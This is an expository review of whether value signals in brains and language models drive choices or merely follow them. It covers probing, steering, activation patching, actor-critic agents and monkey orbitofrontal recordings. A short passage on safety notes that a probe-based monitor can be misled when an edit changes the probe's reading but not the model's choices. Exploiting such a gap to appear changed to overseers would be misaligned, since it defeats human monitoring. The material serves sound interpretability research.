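# Does a value signal cause a choice or follow from it? Evidence from brains and language models

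## What a value signal is, and how it can relate to a choice

A value signal is activity in a brain or artificial neural network from which an observer can estimate how good something is to that system. Neuroscientists have studied these signals for more than twenty years, mostly in people and animals choosing between rewards, and since about 2025 other researchers have looked for them in language models. A value signal could cause a choice, appear after the choice is made, or accompany the choice without affecting it. The usual interpretation is the first, that the system takes an option because it rates that option higher, but the three cases are hard to tell apart by observation alone.

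Suppose a language model is offered two tasks, writing a short story and repairing a spreadsheet formula, and it picks and writes the story. Researchers repeat the exercise with thousands of pairs and estimate one number per task, with higher numbers for tasks the model tends to choose over others. They then train a probe, a small model that predicts each task's number from the language model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). When they offer a new pair, the language model usually picks the task with the higher predicted number. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) based their search for a "preference vector" on this design.

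Such a probe may have found a rating that the network uses to choose, or a trace of a choice already made. If the model favours fiction, the probe may only have found the difference between fiction and spreadsheets.

### Option value, chosen value and choice

Suppose the story is worth 7 to the model and the formula 4. These numbers are the option values, which measure how good each option is to the system, whether or not the system takes it. Neuroscientists usually call them "offer values". The chosen value is the value of the option the system took, so it is 7 if the model writes the story and 4 if it repairs the formula. It is undefined before the choice. A choice signal indicates only which option the system took, not how good that option is.

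"Value difference" can mean the value of one option minus the other in a fixed order, or the value of the chosen option minus that of the unchosen one. If a model chooses between a story and a formula, and the story's value is 3 higher, story minus formula is +3 whichever it chooses. Chosen minus unchosen is +3 if it chooses the story and −3 if it chooses the formula.

| Quantity | Model takes the story | Model takes the formula |
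|---|---|---|
| Option value of the story | 7 | 7 |
| Option value of the formula | 4 | 4 |
| Value difference, story minus formula | +3 | +3 |
| Chosen value | 7 | 4 |
| Value difference, chosen minus unchosen | +3 | −3 |
| Choice signal | story | formula |

The signals in the top three rows, unlike those in the bottom three, do not depend on which option is picked, so a system could compute them before choosing. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) divide the signals of monkeys choosing between juices the same way. They treat offer value as the input to the decision, and chosen value and chosen juice as its output.

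A value difference doesn't have to come from subtracting one option's value from another's. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) contrasts price tags, which give each item its own value, with rock-paper-scissors, where a hand's value depends on the opposing hand. A network might represent a preference for the story over the formula without representing a separate value for each, such as 7 and 4.

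Researchers cannot observe the 7 and the 4 directly. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* points out that behaviour offers no measure of the values relevant to a choice except the choices themselves, and that standard economics responded to this circularity by taking no position on whether people compute values at all. In practice, researchers use a fitted utility, which is a number for each option, estimated from many observed choices so that it best predicts them.

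A common way to estimate it is a Thurstonian model, the kind that Gilg and colleagues fit. The model treats the worth of option *i* on a given occasion as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μᵢ and spread σᵢ, and assumes that the option with the higher draw wins. The probability of taking the story (*s*) over the formula (*f*) is then

P(*s* over *f*) = Φ( (μₛ − μ_f) / √(σₛ² + σ_f²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With means of 7 and 4 and a spread of 2 for each, the story wins about 86 times in 100. The fitting procedure searches for the means that make the recorded choices most probable. The scale is arbitrary: adding 10 to every mean changes no prediction, so a utility of zero has no special meaning.

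Values that fit an agent's choices well describe its behaviour, but they don't show how it made those choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits values to the moves of language models in a game, and it cautions that imperfect reasoning could produce the pattern its choice rule describes in a model that computes no such values. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, gives the example of an agent turning left at a junction, which may have compared two routes, repeated a stored response to a familiar place, or followed a local rule. The turn looks the same in each case.

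### Four causal arrangements

In the standard account, value causes choice. The network assigns 7 to the story and 4 to the formula, compares them and picks the story. If the 7 were lowered to 2, it would pick the formula. In *Neurobiology of Economic Choice*, Padoa-Schioppa (2011) proposes a model of this kind for the brain, in which the values of different goods arise independently and the brain decides by comparing them. A value signal that helps cause the choice is a driving value, and changing it can change what the system picks.

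A choice can also cause the value signal. The network chooses whichever task comes first in the prompt, then retrieves how much that task is worth. Changing this post-choice value does not change that choice.

A signal of the chosen option's value could be useful for later choices even if it played no part in the one just made. An animal that learns from experience has to compare what it expected from the option it took with what it got, and *Active maintenance of eligibility trace in rodent prefrontal cortex* notes that chosen value and outcome together are enough for this comparison. If the animal expected 7 and received 5, the prediction error is −2, and the animal should expect somewhat less from that option next time.

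A third factor may cause both the choice and the signal. In language models, an obvious candidate is topic. The word "story" triggers a learned tendency to write fiction, and it also changes the activations in a way that the probe has learned to score highly because fiction tends to be chosen. Changing the topic would change both the choice and the probe's output, but changing only the activity that the probe reads would not change the choice. *The problem with value* (O'Doherty, 2014) lists several candidates in brains, including the outcome's identity, its salience, and the bodily and motor responses it provokes. *Challenges of Interpreting Frontal Neurons during Value-Based Decision-Making* (Wallis and Rich, 2011) gives the general reason: rewards matter so much to an animal that they affect neural activity widely, including activity with no direct part in the decision.

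The remaining possibility is that the system computes a genuine value before the choice but uses it for something else. For example, the network might rate the story at 7 to decide how confidently to write it, while a separate rule makes the choice. Learning is the best-studied alternative use. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that formal models of behaviour use expected value both to choose and to learn. Choosing means comparing the expected values of the available options and taking the best, while learning means comparing an expected value with the reward received and correcting the expectation. An expected value can therefore be stored well before a choice and still be used only for learning.

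Confidence is a second candidate, especially in language models. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) defines value as the likelihood that the model's current strategy will achieve its goals. A model could use this value to decide whether to persist or backtrack without using it to choose among options. People may also appraise options without choosing between them. *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals* treats appraisal as a process that runs whether or not the person is comparing the options, and that could therefore produce a value signal soon after they appear.

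One system can combine several of these arrangements. A brain may compare the values of its options to make a choice, then keep the value of the chosen one to learn from the result. It is therefore more useful to ask how a particular signal, at a particular place and time, relates to the choice.

"Before the choice" here means before the commitment point, the earliest point after which the option that a system would pick no longer changes. This may come well before any visible response. A language model might settle on the story while it is still processing the prompt. Activity recorded after that is too late to count as before the choice, even if it precedes the first word of the answer. Sion likewise cautions that "pre-output" means only that the measurement came before the response.

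### Reading and changing activity in a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each token position, it keeps a list of numbers. Each layer computes an update from the lists at that position and earlier ones, then adds the update to the list at that position. This running total is the residual stream. In Gemma-3-27B, one of the models that Gilg and colleagues study, the residual stream holds 5,376 numbers per position and passes through about sixty layers.

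Any measurement therefore has two coordinates, a layer and a token position. The position limits what the measurement can mean, because the model processes each token using only the text up to that point. While it processes the first task in the prompt, it has no information about the second, so a measurement there cannot reflect a comparison between them. By the end of the prompt, it has information about both. The layers compute in order, but Sion warns that a profile across them shows a series of transformations, not the time course of a deliberation.

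A linear probe multiplies each number in the residual stream by a weight and adds up the results: predicted value = *w* · *x* + *b*, where *x* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. Researchers fit *w* and *b* to known examples and then test the probe on new ones. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This does not show that the model relies on the information, a point that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes about probing in general.

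To find out whether the model relies on it, researchers change the activations and watch how the model behaves. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where *h* is the original list of activations, *v* is the direction and α is the strength, which may be negative. The direction can be the probe's own weights; *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes using linear directions for both measurement and intervention. Researchers can also restrict the change to certain tokens, such as the words that describe the story, and see whether the model then picks the story more often. In ablation, they instead remove a direction or a feature and see what the model does without it.

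Activation patching uses real activations from another run instead of an artificial push. Suppose a model chooses between the story and the formula in one run, and between a tax form and the formula in another. Researchers copy the activations at one layer and position from the tax-form run into the story run, then let the story run continue. If the model now chooses the formula, the copied activations contained something the choice depends on, which might be a value, a finished decision or a topic.

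An intervention can affect a model's answers and a probe's output separately, so a careful experiment measures both. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) counts how many of the model's answers flip and records how far the probe's output moves. It also checks that the model still gives well-formed answers, since an intervention strong enough to garble them reveals little about what any single feature does.

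### Recording, stimulating and silencing neurons

Recording means placing electrodes in or near neurons and counting their electrical impulses while the animal performs a task. The analyst then tests whether a neuron's firing rate varies with option value, chosen value or the choice itself. Recording is the counterpart of probing a language model, but it gives far less complete access. Miller and colleagues recorded 477 units from six rats, each unit a single neuron or a small cluster, whereas a researcher with a language model's weights can read every activation in it.

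In stimulation, the experimenter passes a small current through an electrode to make nearby neurons fire. This resembles steering, but the current acts on whatever is near the electrode, and neighbouring neurons in a value region may respond to different options. Ballesta and colleagues kept their currents between 5 and 15 millionths of an ampere because a stronger current can spread into nearby nerve fibres and disturb other parts of the brain.

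Silencing temporarily suppresses a brain region's activity. Researchers often do this with optogenetics, making certain neurons sensitive to light and controlling them through an optical fibre. One version excites inhibitory neurons, which then quiet the cells around them. If silencing a region changes choices, the region contributed to them. But silencing disrupts everything the region does, so it cannot by itself show whether choices changed because the values were lost or because the region could no longer compare them.

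### Why researchers want to know

Neuroscientists want to know how and where the brain makes decisions, but researchers who look for evaluation inside language models have other reasons as well. Gilg and colleagues study what they call evaluative representations, which encode how favourable something is to the model in its current context (that an ice cream is good, for example) rather than a descriptive property (that it is cold). They connect these representations to AI welfare, writing that, according to several prominent theories, evaluative representations that help cause choices are necessary, though not sufficient, for a being to matter morally. On such a theory, a rating that the model retrieves only after choosing would not meet the condition, even if a probe could read it accurately.

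The distinction also matters in safety work. A developer who only wants to predict which tasks a model will choose can use any signal that correlates with the choice, as long as conditions stay the same. If the probe has learned to detect topics instead of value, its predictions may fail when a new prompt turns the model against a topic it used to favour. A developer who wants to change the model's preferences needs to edit a driving value. Editing a post-choice value could shift the probe's output as intended without changing the model's choices, and anyone monitoring the probe would wrongly conclude that the preference had changed.

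## Why correlation with choice cannot identify the cause

Systems tend to choose the options they rate highly, so the value of an option, the value of the chosen option and the choice itself vary together on most trials. A signal that tracks one of them will therefore correlate with the others. A small example shows how large these indirect correlations are and which trials can separate the signals.

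### A worked example

Suppose a system faces many pairs of options, A and B. Their values, *a* and *b*, are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The system always chooses the option with the higher value. A researcher records a signal inside the system and measures its correlation with *a*, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The value *a* has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12.

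A signal that carries A's option value is simply *a*, so the correlation is 1.

A bare choice signal, *c*, equals 1 when the system takes A and 0 when it takes B. Its mean is 1/2 and its variance 1/4. For any given *a*, the system takes A whenever *b* is smaller, which happens with probability *a*, so the average of *a* · *c* equals the average of *a*², or 1/3. The covariance is 1/3 − (1/2)(1/2) = 1/12, and

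corr(*a*, *c*) = (1/12) / √(1/12 · 1/4) = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58.

The chosen value, *m*, is the larger of *a* and *b*. Its mean is 2/3 and its variance 1/18. When the system takes A, *m* equals *a*, and these trials contribute the integral of *a*³ from 0 to 1, which is 1/4, to the average of *a* · *m*. When it takes B, the product is *ab*. The average of *ab* over all trials is 1/4, and by symmetry half of that, 1/8, comes from the trials where B wins. The total is 3/8, the covariance is 3/8 − (1/2)(2/3) = 1/24, and

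corr(*a*, *m*) = (1/24) / √(1/12 · 1/18) = √6/4 ≈ 0.61.

A signal that carries no value thus correlates 0.58 with the value of A, almost as strongly as the chosen value does. An option-value signal would not reach 1 either, because recordings are noisy. If the noise had about 1.8 times the variance of the signal, the correlation would drop to 0.6, and a researcher who found 0.6 could not tell which of the three signals had produced it. Collecting more trials would make the estimate more precise without identifying the signal.

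Across all trials, controlling for the value of B makes the problem worse. It raises the correlation between chosen value and *a* from 0.61 to 0.77, because it removes the variation in *m* that came from *b* and leaves the variation that came from *a*. It also raises the correlation between the bare choice signal and *a* from 0.58 to 0.71.

### The trials on which the system takes the other option

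If we keep only the trials on which the system takes B, the choice signal is constant, so it can't correlate with anything. The chosen value on these trials is *b*, and it still correlates with *a* at 0.5. This is because the system takes B only when *b* exceeds *a*, so *a* can be high only when *b* is higher still. Both values have a variance of 1/18 on these trials, and their covariance is 1/4 − (1/3)(2/3) = 1/36, which is half the variance.

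Controlling for *b* on the B trials separates a signal for A's own value from a chosen-value signal. When *b* is 0.8, for example, A's value ranges evenly from 0 to 0.8 while the chosen value stays at 0.8. A signal for A's value still varies with *a*, but any variation left in a chosen-value signal is noise. Three quarters of the variance that *a* had on the B trials remains after the control, which is ample for detecting a real signal.

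| Signal | Correlation with *a*, all trials | Trials where the system takes B | The same trials, *b* held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option value of A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value difference, A minus B | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chosen value | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Choice signal | 0.58 | none (constant) | none (constant) |
| Value difference, chosen minus unchosen | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

Trials on which the system takes A cannot show whether a signal tracks A's value or the value of the chosen option, because on those trials the two are the same number. For this reason, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, treat an action's value on trials when the animal does not take it as crucial to any claim that neurons represent action values. *Signatures of Value Comparison in Ventral Striatum Neurons* describes cells in monkeys that track an offer's value only when the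 monkey chooses it.

A signal that survives the control carries information about the unchosen option, but it may also carry information about the chosen one, as both kinds of value difference do. Holding *a* fixed and varying *b* distinguishes a value difference from A's own value, because only the difference changes. A signal that survives the control still may not cause the choice, because a system could compute the rejected option's value after choosing, in order to judge what it had missed.

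### A learner that computes no values

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a system that had no action values, then looked for them with the standard analysis. Their learner chose repeatedly between two actions with different probabilities of reward. It stored a single number, which set the probability of taking action 1, and each reward or failure raised or lowered that number. It never estimated what either action was worth. They then simulated neurons whose firing followed the probability of taking action 1, with realistic noise.

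The analysis fits a value-learning model to the choices and rewards to estimate each action's value on each trial. A neuron counts as an "action-value neuron" if its activity correlates significantly with exactly one of the two estimated values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that 38% of the simulated neurons met this criterion, against 9.5% expected by chance. The probability of taking action 1 depends on how the two actions compare, so it correlates with both estimated values, in opposite directions. Noise often makes one of these correlations non-significant, so the neuron appears to represent the value of a single action. Controlling for the animal's choice reduced the share only to 36%.

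They also found that slow drift in firing can be mistaken for a value signal. The analysis classified 42% of neurons whose firing drifted at random, with no connection to the task, as action-value neurons. It detected the same share of simulated neurons that did encode action values. Learned values and drifting activity both change slowly from trial to trial, and two slowly changing series often correlate by chance.

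One proposed way to separate values from choice probabilities is to test each neuron against both the sum and the difference of the two actions' values, after learning has settled and with the reward conditions shuffled between trials. If the two values have equal variance, their sum and difference are uncorrelated. A neuron that tracks one action's value should then correlate with both, while a neuron that tracks the probability of choosing an action should correlate only with the difference. In simulations, 32% of action-value neurons and 5% of choice-probability neurons passed by correlating with both.

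This test is better, but a mixture of two post-choice signals could still pass it. In the worked example, chosen value correlates 0.87 with *a* + *b*, and the choice signal correlates 0.82 with *a* − *b*, so a neuron that adds the two signals correlates with both *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Yet on trials where B wins and *b* is fixed, that neuron would not respond to *a*. Mixtures are a practical concern because *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* reports that most neurons carrying an action's value also carried the sum, the difference or both, and only a small number carried the action's value alone.

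### A value output that does not choose

In some artificial networks, the design determines whether a value output affects the choice. One example is the actor-critic network, which is trained by reinforcement learning, meaning that it is rewarded for what it does. It has two outputs, called the actor and the critic. The actor gives the policy, which is a probability for each available action. The critic estimates the total reward to expect from the current situation. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such networks on Atari games and other tasks. In their usual design, the two outputs share every layer except the last.

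When the network plays, it processes the screen, the actor's output gives each possible action a probability, and the program samples one action from those probabilities. None of these steps uses the critic's number, so replacing it with zero in the middle of a game would not change the action probabilities.

The critic matters during training. After an action, the algorithm compares the return *R* (the rewards that followed, plus an estimate of those still to come) with the critic's estimate *V*. The difference, *R* − *V*, is called the advantage, and the update to the actor is proportional to

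∇ log π(action | situation) · (*R* − *V*),

where π is the policy and ∇ log π is the direction of change in the network's weights that makes the action more probable. The advantage plays the part of the animal's prediction error: when it is negative, the network becomes less likely to repeat the action in that situation. The critic's output therefore helps cause later choices and has no effect on the present one.

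Mnih and colleagues also trained networks by Q-learning, in which the network outputs a value for every action and the program takes the action with the highest value, except for occasional random moves to explore. Changing those values can immediately change the action. In both kinds of network, the values predict reward and correlate with successful play, so a researcher who recorded only the values and the moves would not see the difference in wiring.

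An experiment with an actor-critic agent shows how misleading the correlation can be. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to run through obstacle courses towards a coin, which always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end. The critic's output was much higher at the end of a course than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. On ordinary courses, the agent therefore ran straight to the places where the critic's output was highest, as it would if that output were guiding it.

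Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's output peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent guided by that output should have stopped there or come back. They report that the agent instead continued through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, and nothing in training had distinguished these goals.

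### What shared layers leave open

The network's architecture shows only whether the critic's output affects the action. A probe trained on one of the shared layers reads activity that feeds both outputs, so steering that activity could change both the critic's estimate and the agent's action. The policy might depend on a representation of value in those layers, or it might equally depend on something simpler, such as the distance to the end of the course, from which the critic separately computes a value.

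Sharing layers also lets value training alter the policy. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the actor's and the critic's errors are both used to adjust the shared layers. In the Atari game Phoenix, sharing helped when rewards were frequent and hurt when the experimenters hid each reward with 90% probability. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that shared layers remain common, and notes that choosing actions and predicting returns require related but not identical features.

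*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which choosing well and predicting reward require different information. An agent on an assembly line accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. The most compressed representation that allows perfect choices has just two states, "accept" and "reject", and contains no information about how much reward lies ahead. The most compressed representation that predicts reward perfectly has a state for each possible value, which depends on how many parts remain to be inspected. It contains no information about whether the current part is defective, so an agent with only that representation could not choose well.

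Garcin and colleagues then gave the actor and the critic separate layers and trained them on sixteen video games. With one standard algorithm, the actor's layers contained 37% more information about value than the shared layers had, although no part of the training required the actor to represent value. They trace the increase to the critic's influence on which situations the agent visited during training, because the images from those situations contained more information about value. The fraction of the available information that the actor's layers extracted did not change significantly. A probe can therefore find value in the layers that produce a choice because value was easy to read from the input.

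Language models present a similar ambiguity. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 models to pick a preferred word from a short list. The training method makes a favoured answer more probable than a rejected one but sets no target for value. Their measure of internal value was highest on the preferred word in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. Ten other models learned to avoid a word, and the share of trials on which that word scored lowest rose from 21.9% to 27.3%. The researchers infer that the models become more confident after selecting the preferred word, which would make the signal a post-choice value. But the measure would also rise if training increased the word's value and the models chose it for that reason.

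### When the chosen option gives the other one away

Unchosen options help only if a probe decodes them directly from the activations. With two candidates, the probe may instead identify the chosen option and infer the other by elimination. Sion encountered this problem when testing whether a language model represents the path it is about to reject. The probe's target was a location on that path rather than the path's value, but the same problem applies to both.

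Each prompt described a small network of states and rules. Two opening moves, A and B, led into separate branches with rewards at their ends, and the model, Gemma-4-31B-it, had to answer with the letter of the better move. Sion recorded its activations at the last token before the answer. A probe scored each candidate state by combining this recording (the query) with a list of numbers for that state (its key), then picked the candidate with the highest score. The probe's correct answer was the state two steps along the branch the model did not take.

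An early version of the task used the final state of that branch. In all 300 pilot problems, that state had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a program that picked the smallest number would have scored perfectly. Sion dropped this version before studying any activations.

Sion preregistered the test, fixing the probe, the baselines and the criterion for success before opening the test data. Each pair of problems had the same better move but a different unchosen branch. A pair counted as correct only if the probe identified the right state, out of six, in both problems. Guessing independently on each problem would achieve this 1 time in 36, or 0.028. On 293 pairs from 200 families of related problems, the probe scored 0.020. A baseline that used only seven features of the text and the model's answer, with no activations, scored 0.195. The probe had to beat four baselines to meet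 the criterion, and it beat one.

Follow-up work on the development data showed that little could be concluded from this failure. The probe could not reliably identify even states that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen move, although simpler probes decoded the choice itself from the activations with at least 0.97 accuracy. The problem was the keys, which represented each label out of context. When Sion replaced them with activations recorded as the model processed each label in the prompt, the paired score for the unchosen state rose to about 0.69.

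Only two states lay at that depth, one on each branch, so the first probe could have identified the state on the unchosen branch by elimination. A control that identified the state on the chosen branch and then named the other one was more accurate, scoring 0.818. This does not prove that the first probe used elimination, but the task could not rule it out.

The same shortcut is possible with values. If the two values in every pair add up to 10, a chosen value of 7 implies that the other option is worth 3, and a signal for chosen value will have a perfect negative correlation with the value of the unchosen option. The worked example avoids this because *a* and *b* are independent.

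### A bound on what elimination can achieve

Sion solved this by building pairs of problems in which the correct answer changes while everything the shortcut relies on stays the same. Call the problems W and W′, and let X and Y be two candidate states on the unchosen branch. The model's choice, the candidates and their keys are the same in both problems, but the correct answer is X in W and Y in W′. Sion's proposition is that any decoder that receives only the choice, the candidates and their keys has an accuracy of at most 0.5 over such pairs.

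The decoder receives exactly the same input in W and W′, so if it is deterministic, it must give the same answer in both. X is correct only in W, Y is correct only in W′, and any other answer is wrong in both, so the decoder can be right in at most one of the two problems. If the decoder answers at random, giving X with probability *p* and Y with probability *q*, its expected number of correct answers per pair is *p* + *q*. This sum cannot exceed 1, so the expected accuracy is at most 0.5. This bound assumes that the randomness carries no information about which of the two problems the decoder has been given.

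If accuracy were reliably above 0.5, the probe must therefore have used something else, presumably the activations just before the answer. This would still not show that the model had looked ahead along the rejected path. The prompts must differ somewhere for the correct answer to change, and the model could have worked backwards from the rewards.

In the new experiment, which Sion calls H1c, each branch forked into two chains of equal length, one ending in a reward and one in a dead end. Swapping labels in two rules switched which chain on the unchosen branch led to the reward. Both rules came later in the prompt than the labels that supplied the keys, so the swap could not change the keys. Sion confirmed that they were identical bit for bit.

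Sion also corrected the statistics before collecting data. The original plan counted pairs with both answers right and set chance at 0.25, which assumes that the two guesses are independent. But a decoder with no information about the answers will get both right half the time if it always gives opposite answers to the two problems. In simulation, such a decoder passed the original test every time. The revised analysis compared accuracy on single problems with a chance level of 0.5 and treated each family of problems as one unit.

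The probe failed a sensitivity check on the first 2,000 problems, so its chance-level result was inconclusive. It passed after Sion added 3,000 more. On families held out from training, it identified the first state of the chosen branch, out of twelve candidates, with 0.886 accuracy, and the rewarded chain on that branch with 0.756 accuracy. For the unchosen branch, its accuracy was 0.521, not detectably different from 0.5 (p = 0.18, 141 families). That accuracy reached 0.703 when the changed rules came early in the prompt, so that the keys could differ.

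These null results do not show that the model ignores the path it rejects. The preregistered probe was too insensitive for its failure to mean much. H1c used a better instrument, but it was exploratory, tested one model with one type of probe, and included only problems that the model had answered correctly. Sion never ran a confirmatory version, having estimated that a test with 600 families would detect an effect as small as the observed one only about 35% of the time. The contrast between the branches is suggestive, but the closest comparison, with identical keys on the chosen branch as well, uses 26 families selected after the fact. None of these experiments changed the activations, so even a clear success would not have shown whether the model used the information.

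### What should happen when the signal changes

Before researchers change a value signal to test whether it drives a choice, they need to know which option the system would choose without the change. They can find this out for a language model by running the same prompt without the intervention, but for an animal they can only estimate it from similar trials.

| Change to the value signal | Prediction if it is a driving value | Prediction if it is a post-choice value |
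|---|---|---|
| Raise it for the option the system would choose | Same choice | Same choice |
| Lower it for the option the system would choose | Switches, if the change exceeds the gap between the options | Same choice |
| Raise it for the other option | Switches, if the change exceeds the gap | Same choice |
| Lower it for the other option | Same choice | Same choice |

Researchers learn little from raising the value of the leading option, because both accounts predict the same choice. If the story is worth 7 and the formula 4, the system already favors the story and would still choose it at 10. If choices are noisy, raising the value can have a small effect. In the Thurstonian example, adding 3 to the story's value increases its wins from 86 in 100 to 98, while subtracting 3 reduces them to 50. Because the story already wins 86 times, raising its value can add at most 14 wins in 100, and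 a modest experiment could easily miss a change of that size.

Changing a value to see whether the choice reverses is informative only if the change is large enough. In the example with uniform values, adding an amount *d* to the losing option's value reverses the choice when the gap between the two values is smaller than *d*, which happens on a fraction 1 − (1 − *d*)² of trials. Adding 0.1 reverses 19% of choices, and adding 0.2 reverses 36%. A weak intervention could therefore leave most choices unchanged even when the value drives them, and a researcher who tested only pairs with very different values might wrongly conclude that the value follows from the choice.

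A reversal can also mislead, because a signal that represents only the choice may still affect the response. Suppose a language model has chosen the story, and one direction in its activations now represents "story" as opposed to "formula". Later layers use that direction to begin the answer. Pushing the activations towards "formula" will make the model repair the spreadsheet, and pushing them further towards "story" will change nothing, as the table predicts for a value that drives the choice. Yet the direction doesn't represent how good either task is. A probe trained to predict value can easily pick up some of this direction, because choice alone correlates 0.58 with value in the worked example.

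The same objection applies to brains. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein reviewed two studies in which activating striatal neurons changed what animals did. They did not consider either study strong evidence for action values, because such manipulations can also change the choices of a learner that has no values. Ballesta and colleagues, by contrast, hold that earlier work demonstrated that offer values in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex cause choices.

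When an intervention reverses a choice, its strength and timing can help to separate a value signal that drives the choice from a signal that reflects a choice already made. If the signal drives the choice, a small change should reverse only close decisions, and the change needed should grow with the difference in value between the options. A choice signal that no longer carries this difference need not show that pattern, although a hesitant choice might be easier to overturn for other reasons. In a language model, researchers can also intervene before any choice between the options exists, by changing the activations on the words that describe the first option before the model has read the second. A reversal caused this way cannot come from overwriting a finished decision, though it could still come from changing the model's representation of what the option is.

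## Recordings from animals: the value of each offer and the value of the option taken

Before changing a value signal, an experimenter has to find one. In recordings from single neurons, the standard method is regression. The experimenter counts a neuron's impulses in a fixed window of every trial, such as the half second after an offer appears, and fits

firing rate = β₀ + β₁ · *x* + noise,

where *x* is a candidate variable: the value of one offer, the chosen value, or a choice indicator that equals 1 for one option and 0 for the other. If β₁ is further from zero than chance would explain, the neuron's firing varies with *x*. A neuron that fires less as value rises carries as much information as one that fires more, so β₁ can have either sign.

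Because the candidate variables are correlated, one neuron often passes the test for several of them. The experimenter can then compare how much of the variation in firing each variable explains, or enter several into one regression, where each coefficient measures what its variable explains beyond the others. Both methods need trials in which the variables do not rise and fall together.

### Monkeys choosing between juices

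In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobe just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. In a later version of the task, described in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, the monkey looks at the centre of a screen, and after half a second a set of coloured squares appears on each side. The colour indicates which juice is offered, and the number of squares indicates how much. The monkey must keep looking at the centre for another one to two seconds, until a signal allows it to move its eyes to the offer it wants.

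The experimenters infer the juices' relative value from the monkey's choices. Shi, Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, use the formula

P(choose B) = Φ( a₀ + a₁ log(q_B / q_A) ),

where q_A and q_B are the amounts on offer. The monkey is indifferent when q_B / q_A equals exp(−a₀/a₁). Suppose this ratio is 3, so that one unit of juice A is worth three units of B, and suppose a₁ is also 3. Offered one unit of A or two of B, the monkey takes A on 89% of trials and B on 11%. The table gives the values, in units of B, for several such offers.

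| Offer | Usual choice | Value of offer B | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A or 1 B | A | 1 | 3 |
| 1 A or 2 B | A | 2 | 3 |
| 1 A or 4 B | B | 4 | 4 |
| 1 A or 6 B | B | 6 | 6 |
| 2 A or 2 B | A | 2 | 6 |

As the amount of B rises from 1 to 6 against a single unit of A, a cell that tracks the value of offer B changes its firing rate at every step. A chosen-value cell fires at a constant rate while the monkey takes A and starts to change only when the monkey switches to B. A cell that tracks the chosen juice changes once, at the switch. Doubling the amount of A, as in the last row, raises the chosen value from 3 to 6 but leaves the value of offer B at 2.

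Padoa-Schioppa and Assad divided each trial into seven time windows, used an analysis of variance to find cells whose firing differed between trials, and tested which variables best explained the differences. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) summarise the results in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*. Offer value cells encoded the value of one of the two juices, chosen value cells encoded the value of the juice the monkey took, and "taste" cells, which later papers call chosen juice cells, encoded which juice the monkey took. These variables explained the activity better than the many alternatives tested, including the difference between the two values and their sum. The main data set that Shi and colleagues analyse has similar numbers of each type, with 183 offer value cells, 174 chosen value cells and 160 chosen juice cells.

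The recordings also ruled out a simple motor explanation. A cell that encoded the value of apple juice did so whether the juice appeared on the left or the right, and chosen value cells responded in the same way whichever direction the eyes had to move. In a follow-up, *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) varied the alternative. Cells that encoded the value of one juice did so regardless of which other juice was available, so they signaled the value of that juice itself and not its value relative to the alternative. However, Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe experiments in which the cells adjusted their scale when the offers changed, so that the same range of firing rates covered a different range of values. This adjustment took at least 10 to 20 trials.

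### Input and output in one region

Padoa-Schioppa and his colleagues propose that the comparison happens in the orbitofrontal cortex, since it contains both the values that a comparison needs and the results it would produce. In Shi and colleagues' version, offer value cells combine sensory information, memory and the animal's internal state. They feed a circuit of chosen juice and chosen value cells, which compares the values. Other regions then hold the outcome in memory and turn it into a movement.

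Finding these signals together is weaker evidence than it seems, because many brain regions carry chosen-value signals. *Autocorrelation structure at rest predicts value correlates of single neurons* compares 310, 214 and 333 neurons from three regions of the monkey prefrontal cortex, including the orbitofrontal cortex, and finds very similar chosen-value signals in all three when the monkeys chose. *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* reports chosen-value signals in the gustatory cortex, which processes taste, soon after the offers appear, but no systematic encoding of the offers' individual values. The natural explanation is that the gustatory cortex receives the result of a comparison made elsewhere, and the same could be true of the orbitofrontal cortex.

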